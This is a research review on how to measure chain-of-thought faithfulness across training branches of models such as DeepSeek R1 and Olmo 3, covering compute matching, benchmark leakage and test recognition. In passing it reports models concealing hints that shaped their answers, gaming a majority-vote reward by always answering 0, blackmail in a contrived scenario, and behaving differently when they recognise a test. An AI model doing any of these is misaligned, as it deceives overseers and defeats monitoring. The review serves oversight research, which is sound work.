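DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 from V3-Base, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Comparing them is therefore not a comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and the two models differ in at least five ways.

| Difference | R1-Zero | R1 | How it could affect a faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start traces | None | Conversational chains, rewritten from R1-Zero's | Could teach a style of explanation that doesn't match how the model reaches its answers |
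| Language reward | None | Rewards words in the intended language | Could make disclosures easier for a judge to find |
| Second SFT | None | Selected reasoning and general text | Could pass on whatever the selection favoured |
| Preference reward | None | Final 400 steps | Could discourage chains that state an unsafe motive |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,400 updates | 1,700 in the last stage, plus an earlier stage | Could strengthen or weaken any effect of the reward |

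Suppose that R1 mentioned planted hints 60% of the time and R1-Zero 40%. We couldn't tell from the scores alone why they differ. The cold-start traces could have taught R1 to explain itself more openly, or R1-Zero's longer reinforcement learning might have reduced disclosure. The two models might also be equally open, and the judge might have missed some of R1-Zero's disclosures because its chains mix English and Chinese.

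The two parts of the preference reward affect the chain differently. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, while the harmlessness reward model scored the reasoning as well. For the second round of SFT, DeepSeek also selected chains by appearance. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train reasoning models, notes that DeepSeek filtered out chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.

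Even the amount of reinforcement learning is hard to compare. According to the same review, it is unclear whether the second SFT restarted from V3-Base. If it did, R1's own weights went through only the last 1,700 updates, or about 0.9 million responses at 512 per update, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. But R1 also benefited indirectly from R1-Zero's training, through the cold-start traces.

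A researcher who wants to compare R1-Zero with R1 has to test both in one study, because scores for the same model can differ between studies. Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8% for R1, while Anthropic measured 39%. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the version of R1 he used through an online service, and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement.

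### Olmo 3 RL-Zero and Think

The Olmo 3 pair is easier to study because Ai2 published the data and the intermediate checkpoints. RL-Zero and the 7-billion-parameter Think model start from the same base model and use similar reinforcement learning algorithms. But only Think went through SFT and DPO before reinforcement learning, and most versions of RL-Zero trained on a single subject instead of a mixture. A difference between RL-Zero and Think could therefore come from the teacher models, DPO, the subjects or the amount of training.

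The shared base model could also hide a difference between RL-Zero and Think. If the two turn out to be equally faithful, the reason may be the thinking traces in the base model's mid-training data.

No published study appears to have compared the faithfulness of R1-Zero with R1, or of Olmo 3 RL-Zero with Think. The closest result is for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, where the version trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning scored 12 points lower on RFEval than the version trained with reinforcement learning alone.

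*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared the Olmo 3 branches on a different property, the variety of their answers. It sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, Think kept 38% of the base model's diversity and RL-Zero kept 93%.

RL-Zero's training may have changed the model less than Think's did. On GSM8K school mathematics problems, the base model answered 56% correctly on a single attempt and Think answered 93%, while the RL-Zero versions scored between 49% and 61%. A faithfulness test on these problems would compare a strong reasoner with models about as accurate as their base, so it would need to control for capability.

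The same study shows how much a stage's effect depends on what came before. Think and Instruct both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but with different data. After SFT, Think had 62% less diversity than the base model, and Instruct had 38% less. DPO removed a further 4% in Think and 23% in Instruct. RLVR, the final stage, then restored 4% in Think but removed 5% in Instruct.

### Habits inherited from a teacher

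SFT on another model's traces combines the effect of the objective, imitation, with the effect of the teacher model's tendencies. For Think-SFT, "the effect of SFT" means the effect of imitating QwQ and R1. If those models often fail to mention a hint that influenced their answers, a student may learn to do the same. A teacher that mentioned such hints more often might produce a student that did too, even with an identical loss.

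Which traces are selected can also matter. The Qwen team excluded cold-start traces that showed guesswork or contradicted their final answers. *Open weight training practices* warns that such filters could keep examples in which a model did something undesirable without mentioning it, and remove similar examples in which the model did mention it.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports an experiment that separated the effect of the teacher model from that of the prompts. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 SFT data and assembled four sets of responses: the original ones from QwQ and R1, and new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They trained a copy of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set, then tested each copy for three traits.

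Two of the traits, doubting that the current year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, appeared after training on Gemini's responses but not after training on Olmo's original ones. The third, expressing negative emotion when the model was repeatedly told it was wrong, barely varied with the teacher. For either teacher, it was weaker with the Olmo prompts than with Gemini's usual training data.

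The researchers then tried to remove the inherited traits. Replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's on the 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date was enough to remove the doubts about the date, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Deleting traces that conceal a hint may therefore fail to remove a teacher's habit of concealing hints, while replacing them with traces from a model that conceals hints less often might work.

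None of these traits is a habit of disclosure, so these experiments don't test whether students inherit such habits. A direct test would be to choose teachers with different disclosure rates, have each answer the same prompts, and train a separate copy of one checkpoint on each set of answers. If the students' disclosure rates followed their teachers', much of the apparent effect of SFT would be due to the choice of teacher.

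### Arms that separate objective from data

Researchers call a branch an arm when they train it for a particular comparison. Training four arms from the same checkpoint on the same prompts would separate most of the factors that the published pairs combine.

| Arm | Who writes the responses | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | The model, afresh during training | Successes and failures |
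| SFT on accepted answers | The model, before training | Successes, with their reasoning |
| SFT on a teacher's traces | Another model | The teacher's reasoning and answers |
| SFT with reasoning removed | The same teacher | The teacher's answers only |

Comparing training on the teacher's traces with training on the model's own accepted answers shows the effect of the teacher. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's responses shows what the reasoning contributed. Comparing the two arms in which the model learns from its own text gives the best estimate of the training objective's effect. All four arms must exclude problems that the starting checkpoint never solves, because it has no accepted answers for them.

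RLVR and SFT on accepted answers have more in common than their names suggest. With a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reinforcement learning update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Wrong answers contribute nothing to the update, so it makes the model's correct answers more likely, exactly as SFT on those answers would. Subtracting the group's average reward lets failures contribute to each update, but with eight attempts per question it only multiplies the average update by 7/8. RLVR still differs from SFT in that it keeps generating new answers as the model changes, gives more weight to problems the model often solves, and usually limits and rescales the updates. A large difference in faithfulness between these two arms would suggest that one of those features caused it.

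In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained one arm only on successes and another only on failures, using science problems. Both arms reached about the same single-attempt accuracy as the standard method, whether trained on 8 problems or 1,024. Measuring faithfulness in the same arms would show whether penalising failures affects it.

Training all the arms is feasible at the size of the smaller Olmo model. *Aletheia* (2026) trained Olmo 3 7B to judge code with reinforcement learning, DPO, and RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best answers. Reinforcement learning with written thinking was the most accurate on every test, and RAFT narrowly beat DPO. Whether the model wrote out its thinking mattered more than the other features varied in the study. These scores measure how well the model judges code, not how faithful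 its reasoning is.

A researcher can also keep the problems and the starting model the same and change only the reward. Rahman and colleagues replaced the correctness reward with one for agreeing with the majority of the model's own attempts. After 846 training steps with this reward on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated in one response that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. In another, it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. The model had learned to give the same answer every time, which guaranteed agreement. In both responses the reward had separated the answer from the reasoning, though two examples can't show how often this happens.

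Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found a milder separation in models that reason about images. As reinforcement learning continued, accuracy rose, but the final answers agreed less often with the reasoning. Rewarding agreement restored it. But combining that reward with training examples with misleading captions made training unstable and risked the model falling back on shortcuts.

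The equivalent experiment for DPO is to change some of the preference pairs and retrain. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used a model's internal activity to find the pairs in OLMo 2's DPO data that caused a harmful behaviour, then confirmed the link by retraining on modified data. Ai2 describes similar work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, which traced a safety regression in Ai2's open post-training recipe to individual preference examples. The same method could identify which pairs, if any, caused the rise in concealment after DPO in Olmo 3.

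### Changing only the RLVR data

The RLVR runs by Xiong and colleagues also use a branch design, because copies of the same model received the same kind of reward and differed mainly in their training data. The table gives the highest monitorability score (out of 1) that each of four arms reached. "Instructions" means instruction-following problems.

| Starting model | Instructions only | All data | All except instructions | All except instructions, then instructions |
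|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Adding instruction data to the mixture raised the peak by 0.09 in one model and 0.08 in the other. The distilled R1 model peaked lower on instruction data alone than on the mixture without instructions. The two-phase arm scored highest, but it trained for 1,200 steps, while the other three arms trained for 800. A 1,200-step run on the full mixture would show how much the order of the data mattered.

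Greater ability doesn't explain the benefit of instruction data. Among checkpoints that had not trained on such data, those that followed instructions better were not clearly easier to monitor. Training only on instruction data also substantially lowered the distilled R1 model's overall performance. By contrast, training Qwen3-4B on science data made its reasoning significantly harder to monitor on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance.

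The difficulty of the training problems mattered as much as their subject. Xiong and colleagues trained the distilled R1 model for 400 steps on mathematics problems that it had solved in at least half of 16 attempts, on harder ones, or on a mixture. Average monitorability was 0.39 after the easy problems, 0.36 after the mixture and 0.21 after the hard ones. On mathematics tests, the score after hard problems was only 0.06. They suggest that the model succeeded too rarely to learn a consistent way of reasoning. When every attempt at a problem fails, each attempt's reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so models trained for the same number of steps may have learned different amounts.

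In the same study, raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved performance but lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Monitorability fell even though the arm with the higher limit could use more compute at every step.

To test whether answers depended on the reasoning, they changed the conclusion at the end of a reasoning draft and checked whether the model's answer changed. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that were easier to monitor were usually also more responsive to the altered draft. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by the attention measurements, that answers came to depend less on the reasoning as monitorability rose. Results for the distilled R1 model were less consistent. In some tests, Qwen3-32B wrote the drafts, so neither model was responding to its own text.

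Both starting models already wrote long chains of thought, so the experiment shows how RLVR data change an existing style of reasoning, but not what RLVR would do to a base model.

### Four ways to match compute

Experimenters can match two branches on the number of training tokens, weight updates, or floating-point operations, or on the accuracy at which training stops. These criteria usually require different amounts of training.

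A model with $N$ parameters takes roughly $2N$ operations to generate a token and $6N$ to train on one. SFT on existing text therefore takes about $6N$ operations per token, while RLVR takes about $8N$ because the model generates each token before training on it. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters generates 4,000-token responses. Each RLVR update uses 64 questions with 8 attempts at each, so 500 updates cover 1.02 billion tokens and take $5.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Each SFT update uses 64 responses. For the accuracy row, suppose SFT reaches the RLVR arm's accuracy after 1,500 updates.

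| SFT matched to RLVR by | SFT updates | SFT tokens (billions) | SFT operations ($10^{19}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 500 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1,500 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| Tokens | 4,000 | 1.02 | 4.3 |
| Operations | 5,333 | 1.37 | 5.7 |

Using 512 responses in each SFT update would match the number of updates and the number of tokens. SFT would still use a quarter fewer operations, and matching the operations would take a third more tokens. The accuracies would then be equal only by chance.

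The answer also depends on whether the comparison counts the compute used to generate the SFT traces. If a teacher with 32 billion parameters wrote them, each token took another 64 billion operations, on top of the 42 billion for training the student. The total of 106 billion is nearly twice the 56 billion that RLVR uses per token. A developer with a fixed budget should include the teacher's compute unless the traces already exist, while a researcher studying how training changed the student's weights can leave it out.

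Matching checkpoints by accuracy estimates the objective's direct effect on faithfulness, because it removes the effect that comes through capability. The other three ways of matching allow accuracy to differ. A researcher can save checkpoints throughout both runs and plot faithfulness against each of the four quantities, rather than choosing one in advance. If one run is more faithful under all four comparisons, compute is unlikely to explain the difference.

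Models with equal accuracy can still differ in how long they reason. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) covers several arms, all trained from the post-trained Qwen3-4B to reason more briefly. The starting model scored 89% on 500 competition mathematics problems, using an average of 5,497 reasoning tokens. One arm, GLP, scored 90% with 893 tokens, so its accuracy nearly matches the starting model's with about one-sixth the reasoning tokens. Another arm used only 436 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 69%.

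### Testing whether compute explains the effect of reasoning traces

Rahman and colleagues noticed that the same reinforcement learning had different effects on different starting models. When they trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 updates, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. The Llama model improved less on new problems, and more of its correct answers followed reasoning that didn't support them. Because the two models differ in size, architecture and pretraining, the researchers then trained several arms from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model.

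Their design tested every combination of two choices. Some arms first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and others did not. Each arm then had SFT on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full thinking traces (about 1 billion tokens) or only the final solutions (about 0.27 billion). All the arms then had reinforcement learning under three kinds of weak supervision: only eight problems, a reward based on majority vote, or wrong answer labels for 70% of the problems.

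With eight problems or a majority-vote reward, the arms trained on thinking traces improved on new problems. The arm trained on 52 billion extra tokens of mathematical text but no traces did not, although it received about 50 times as many tokens as the arm trained only on traces. Total compute therefore can't explain why the traces helped the models generalise. Training on both the mathematical text and the traces gave the best results in all three settings.

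To measure faithfulness, Rahman and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the reasoning in a response supported its answer. SFT on thinking traces raised the share of responses that passed, and adding the mathematical text raised it further. They published these rates as curves over training, not as numbers. Each point represents 128 responses to only eight training problems. On a separate sample of 16 responses, o3's agreement with two other judges was 0.75 and 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

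The compute argument is weaker for faithfulness than for generalisation. The traces arm trained on nearly four times as many SFT tokens as the solutions arm, and the extra mathematical text is a poor substitute for more SFT. Training the solutions arm for about eleven passes through its data instead of three would control for this more closely. The judge also measured agreement between reasoning and answer, not dependence or disclosure.

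Removing the traces left some of the reasoning in place. In the example that Rahman and colleagues print, the final solution still works through a limit problem in five steps. The solutions arm lacked the longer exploration that came before the final solution. An arm trained on bare answers would show whether the worked solution has any effect of its own.

### Separating the weights from the written reasoning

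A comparison between Think and Instruct changes the weights, but it also changes the format, because only Think writes a trace before its answer. The empty thinking block that *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used with the Think checkpoints separates the two. For a measure that works with or without a trace, the difference splits into two parts:

$$F(T_{\text{trace}}) - F(I) = [F(T_{\text{trace}}) - F(T_{\text{empty}})] + [F(T_{\text{empty}}) - F(I)].$$

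$T$ is Think and $I$ is Instruct. The first bracket compares the same weights with and without a trace, so it measures the effect of writing the trace. The second bracket compares two sets of weights that both answer without a trace.

When Think answered without a reasoning trace, its accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on a coding test, but its answers were no more varied. The researchers concluded that training had built the loss of diversity into the weights and that the written reasoning did not cause it. They measured diversity only in the final answers, so the reasoning itself may have varied more.

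Branches of one base model can respond quite differently to a control that replaces their reasoning with a short filler sentence. Zhao and colleagues tested this control on five models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. On multi-step spatial questions, it raised SpaceR's accuracy from 54.4% to 60.5% and left Vision-R1's at 54.4%.

The control needs some adaptation for faithfulness tests. A response without a trace has no reasoning in which to mention a hint, so its disclosure rate is undefined. The researcher can still measure how often the hint changes the answer. To test how well explanations predict behaviour, the researcher can have the model answer immediately and then explain its choice to the user. Running Think and RL-Zero both this way and with their usual reasoning would show whether any difference in predictability remains when neither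 model has a trace to draw on.

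## Leakage of test material and recognition of tests

Branches of one base model share whatever test material was in its training data, but their later training may add more. Three problems can follow. In item leakage, the training data contain test items or reworded copies of them. In format practice, the model has trained on the same kind of question but not on the items themselves. In test recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, the model infers that a prompt is a test and may then behave differently. These problems can occur separately. For example, a newly written exam question with planted metadata is not in the training data, but its format may be familiar and the model may still recognise it as a test.

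### How memorized answers lower dependence

If a model has memorized that the answer to a problem is 7, changing a step in its derivation may leave the answer at 7. The written steps are unnecessary on that problem, even if the model needs them on new ones. Let $m$ be the share of test items whose answers a checkpoint has memorized, and $D$ its dependence on the rest. If dependence is zero on the memorized items, then

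$$D_{\text{measured}} = (1 - m)\,D.$$

Suppose $D$ is 60% for both an SFT checkpoint and the RLVR checkpoint trained from it. The SFT checkpoint has memorized none of the test items, but the RLVR data included some of them, and the RLVR checkpoint has memorized 30% of the test items. If answers to memorized items don't depend on the written reasoning, measured dependence falls from 60% to 42%. A researcher could easily attribute the 18-point drop to the reward, although SFT on the same items might have caused the same drop.

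Leakage in pretraining harms the comparison less because every checkpoint in the lineage inherits it. If two checkpoints have true dependence of 40% and 60% and both have memorized 25% of the items, their measured dependence is 30% and 45%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, but its direction is still correct. This doesn't necessarily hold when comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model may memorize more of the same text.

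Keeping only the questions a model answers correctly can increase the share of memorized ones. Suppose a model has memorized 20 of 100 questions. If it answers all 20 correctly and half of the other 80, the memorized share rises from 20% to 33%. Matching checkpoints by accuracy can also fail, because memorized answers raise a score without raising ability.

In a disclosure test, a model that has memorized the right answer will probably ignore a cue pointing to a wrong one. Leakage therefore lowers the follow rate and leaves fewer cases for measuring concealment.

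### Random rewards and memorized mathematics

A shared base model makes $m$ equal across checkpoints only if later training doesn't change how readily the model retrieves what it memorized. Experiments with meaningless rewards suggest that training can change this. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual reinforcement learning method but assigned rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

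Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem. It reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. When one prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and the correct answer, 7. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the truncated questions.

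Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by making the model retrieve memorized answers.

Random rewards can have a consistent effect because the training algorithm limits how far an update can move a token's probability, for example to 20% either way. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit can restrain it, and random updates raise its probability on average. A token at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward updates roughly cancel. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues think this was mainly a habit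 of reasoning in computer code, which rose from 65% of Qwen's responses to over 90%, while Wu and colleagues think it was the memorized answers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of retrieval inside the model. As training with incorrect rewards continued, Qwen became better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Scaling certain neurons in its middle layers could raise or lower its performance on the contaminated problems. Llama and OLMo 2 did not show this pattern. But for the internal tests, the researchers treated every question whose answer went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

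If they are right, a shared base model isn't a sufficient control. Suppose a base model has stored the answers to 40% of the items but retrieves only a quarter of those, and RLVR teaches it to retrieve them all. With a true dependence of 60%, the measured figure falls from 54% to 36%, even though later training added no test items. RLVR caused this drop, but the drop wouldn't occur on new problems.

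The calculation may overestimate the loss. Qwen often gave coherent reasoning with its answers to truncated problems, so it may have memorized whole derivations and still relied on the written steps to reach the answer. Altering the steps on MATH-500 and LiveMathBench, before and after training with random rewards, would show whether the model retrieves answers without using the steps.

Later work disputes the contamination explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) accepts that Qwen had seen some of the benchmarks but argues that the odd results depend on how well a model already suits the task, whether or not the benchmarks leaked. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the explanation based on update limits and argues that a stronger model simply has fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the question open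 because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

### The random-reward check in Olmo 3

To test for leakage, Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model on the RL-Zero problems with random rewards unrelated to correctness. Scores on their benchmarks stayed flat or fell, and they took this as evidence that they had removed the test material from the base model's data.

More recent results make this check harder to interpret. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 7B checkpoints with random rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. At a checkpoint early in mid-training, accuracy rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, because four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. The problems were synthetic, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gain. The average gain exceeded 10 points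 at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, and at another, accuracy fell by 11.8 points.

The starting model affects the gain from random rewards even when the training responses are the same. Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint wrote the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. They also found large gains from random rewards late in Olmo 3 7B's mid-training. A gain from random rewards therefore doesn't prove leakage. The absence of a gain is some evidence that the test is clean, but it could also reflect the checkpoint or luck in a particular run.

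### Searching the training data

When training data is open, researchers can search it for test items. Ettinger and colleagues filtered Olmo 3's post-training data, removing examples that shared at least half of a test item's eight-word sequences, with exceptions for common phrases and mathematical symbols. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the published data again for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They found that the Instruct branch's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

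Sharing a base model can't control for this kind of leak. If the Instruct model had memorized all those answers, a true dependence of 60% on ZebraLogic would appear as about 30% after RLVR. The real distortion is probably smaller, because RLVR never shows the model the written answer.

Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words or teach the method needed to solve it. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the harder CodeForces problems. The duplicates appeared in pretraining, SFT and DPO data, so a model's exposure to them can grow over several training stages. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

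Exposure to test items doesn't always improve scores. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice, with and without the contaminated examples. Contamination inflated scores on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. But the model scored higher on GSM8K without the leaked copies, even though they covered the whole benchmark, probably because their format differed from the test's. The share of test items found in the training data is therefore a poor estimate of $m$, and researchers still have to test what each checkpoint has memorized.

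Such a search can cover every training stage for Olmo 3, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, but only post-training for Tülu 3. For Qwen and DeepSeek, outsiders have to infer leakage from behaviour, as Wu and colleagues did. They found similar memorization in Qwen3, which many of the faithfulness experiments described earlier use. The box puzzle largely avoids the problem because a program generates its items.

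### Practice on the test's format

A model can improve on a test without having seen any of its items. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves. Scores on a separate set of detective stories stayed flat, but Olmo was near chance on those, so they were unlikely to reveal a transferable skill.

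The effect also appeared at a realistic level of contamination. When the researchers added four duplicates per test item to 10,000 ordinary SFT examples, the Olmo 3 base model finished 11.4 points above an uncontaminated run on the unseen half. About six of those points came from the uncontaminated run getting worse late in training.

The formula for memorized items doesn't cover this case, since the model had no stored answers to the unseen half. Practice might teach it to solve such problems with fewer written steps, which would lower dependence, or to carry out the steps more accurately, which could raise it. Removing leaked items from the test would not remove either effect.

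Format practice can also make RLVR look more powerful than it is. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat template than without it, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, arguing that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting alone achieves. Ettinger and colleagues reduced the problem for RL-Zero by using simple prompts and removing special answer formatting from the tests. A faithfulness study should prompt its base model with the same care.

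### Test recognition across the Olmo 3 stages

Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think model writes in its chain of thought that it may be in a test nearly twice as often as the Olmo 3 Think model of the same size. The only difference between the two is that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) starts from this finding.

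Bharadwaj and Kirk traced the statements through training by having each checkpoint answer 444 harmful or adversarial requests eight times each. The statements were rare in the base model, common after SFT, much rarer after DPO, and more common again during RLVR. From step 50 to step 2,300 of RLVR, their rate rose about 1.5-fold on average across five benchmarks, and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress, the most realistic of the five. The average rise is smaller than the reported doubling, even though it covers more training, so the size of the effect depends on the prompts.

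The SFT data offer a simple explanation for the first increase. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data, 21% of the SFT responses, which came from DeepSeek-R1, mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred DPO responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that DPO reduced these mentions because even its preferred responses contained fewer of them than the SFT data. But the DPO loss rewards the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, which here favours mentioning a test. The fall must have some other cause, such as another feature of the preferred responses that makes such remarks less likely.

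*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested both sizes of Olmo 3 on 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The table gives the percentage of responses in which a judge found any sign that the model recognized a test. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B (%) | Olmo 3 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.9 |
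| SFT | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Think | 3.2 | 6.1 |

The rise at SFT appears in both studies, and so does the later rise during RLVR in the larger model. The sharp fall at DPO doesn't appear on the MASK prompts at 32 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as recognition. A model that responds to a harmful request by writing that the user may be testing its limits hasn't necessarily recognised a benchmark.

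A model's written output is also a poor guide to what it represents internally. Heidari and colleagues built a probe to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations by the model's internal activity. The probe worked to some extent on the base models, improved after SFT and then changed little. Yet across six models, its score for a prompt was almost unrelated to whether the response mentioned a test (correlation at most 0.19). Pushing the internal activity in the direction the probe had found made the models mention tests more often, so the two are connected. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it.

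The effect of model size on evaluation awareness is uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models and reports that awareness increases regularly with size, after excluding Qwen because its unusual pattern suggested benchmark contamination. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no regular increase across 11 models. Within Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the internal signal of awareness sometimes weakened as model size increased.

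### What recognition could do to cue tests

Metadata that gives away the answer is unusual in an exam question, so a checkpoint may suspect that it is being tested. It may then ignore the planted answer, or mention the metadata because it expects someone to check. Either response would make the late checkpoint look more faithful than it is in ordinary use. The earlier study by Goodfire and the AI Security Institute found a similar distortion in safety tests, where responses that mentioned a possible test refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often. Prompts that look like tests may also lead to refusals for other reasons. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to the same question, the difference in refusals generally grew during RLVR but varied widely between checkpoints.

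In the planted-answer experiment on Olmo 3 32B, the share of answers that the cue changed fell from 11% to 7% between DPO and RLVR. On the MASK prompts, stated recognition of tests rose by 2.3 points between the same two stages. If it rose by a similar amount on exam questions, and every additional response that mentioned a test would otherwise have followed the cue, stated recognition could explain just over half of the fall. Its true contribution is probably much smaller, since most responses don't follow the cue anyway, but this rough estimate doesn't limit how much unstated recognition could contribute.

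Researchers should therefore record whether each chain mentions a test and report the cue results with and without those chains, though this won't remove the problem. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, and warns against assuming that a model which stops mentioning tests has stopped recognising them. To study where in training models start mentioning tests, researchers can use cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, which has five checkpoints from a replication of the first 100 steps of Ai2's SFT.

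### Remedies and their limits

Questions written after the last checkpoint in the comparison prevent item leakage. But models may still have practiced the question format in training, and the questions stop being new once developers can train on them. Programs can generate new items indefinitely, but these cover a narrow range of reasoning and may look even more like tests.

Searching open data for test items can miss reworded ones, as Spiesberger and colleagues showed, but a broader search can flag too many. Esther Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, studied the removal of test items from mathematics data for RLVR. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled removals were wrongly flagged because they were different problems. In their programming data, Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of matches above 0.8 were real duplicates, so a threshold that works for one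 subject may fail in another. When Xin added a judge to review the matches, the method was right about 98% of the time and found about 98% of the known duplicates among the candidates. A faithfulness study could use such a method to drop leaked items from the test set, where losing a few good questions does little harm.

Changing the numbers in a problem so that its answer changes is a more direct test of memorization. A checkpoint that gives the old answer to the new problem has probably recalled it. If the two versions are equally difficult, comparing dependence on them also gives an estimate of the memorized share:

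$$\hat{m} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{original}}}{D_{\text{altered}}}.$$

If dependence is 42% on the original problems and 60% on the altered ones, the estimate is 30%. Rewording a problem while keeping its answer is less useful, because the model may still recognise it. New numbers can make a calculation harder, which would raise dependence for reasons unrelated to memory. Running the same pairs of problems at every checkpoint helps, since a difference in difficulty should affect all the checkpoints in roughly the same direction.

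The best available precaution against test recognition is to present the cue in several ways, such as in metadata, in a user's passing remark, or in a note in a document the model has to read. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the ability of 37 open models to identify tests mostly reflected sensitivity to benchmark format, so prompts that don't look like benchmarks should reduce recognition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depends more on whether the task itself is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is, so adding realistic details around an implausible request may do little. Because some cues will be more persuasive than others, it is more useful to compare checkpoints within each format. If disclosure rises during RLVR when the answer is in the metadata but not when a user mentions it in passing, the model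 has probably learned something about that kind of test, and the rise shouldn't count as a general gain in faithfulness.

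## A worked design: sample sizes, controls and predictions

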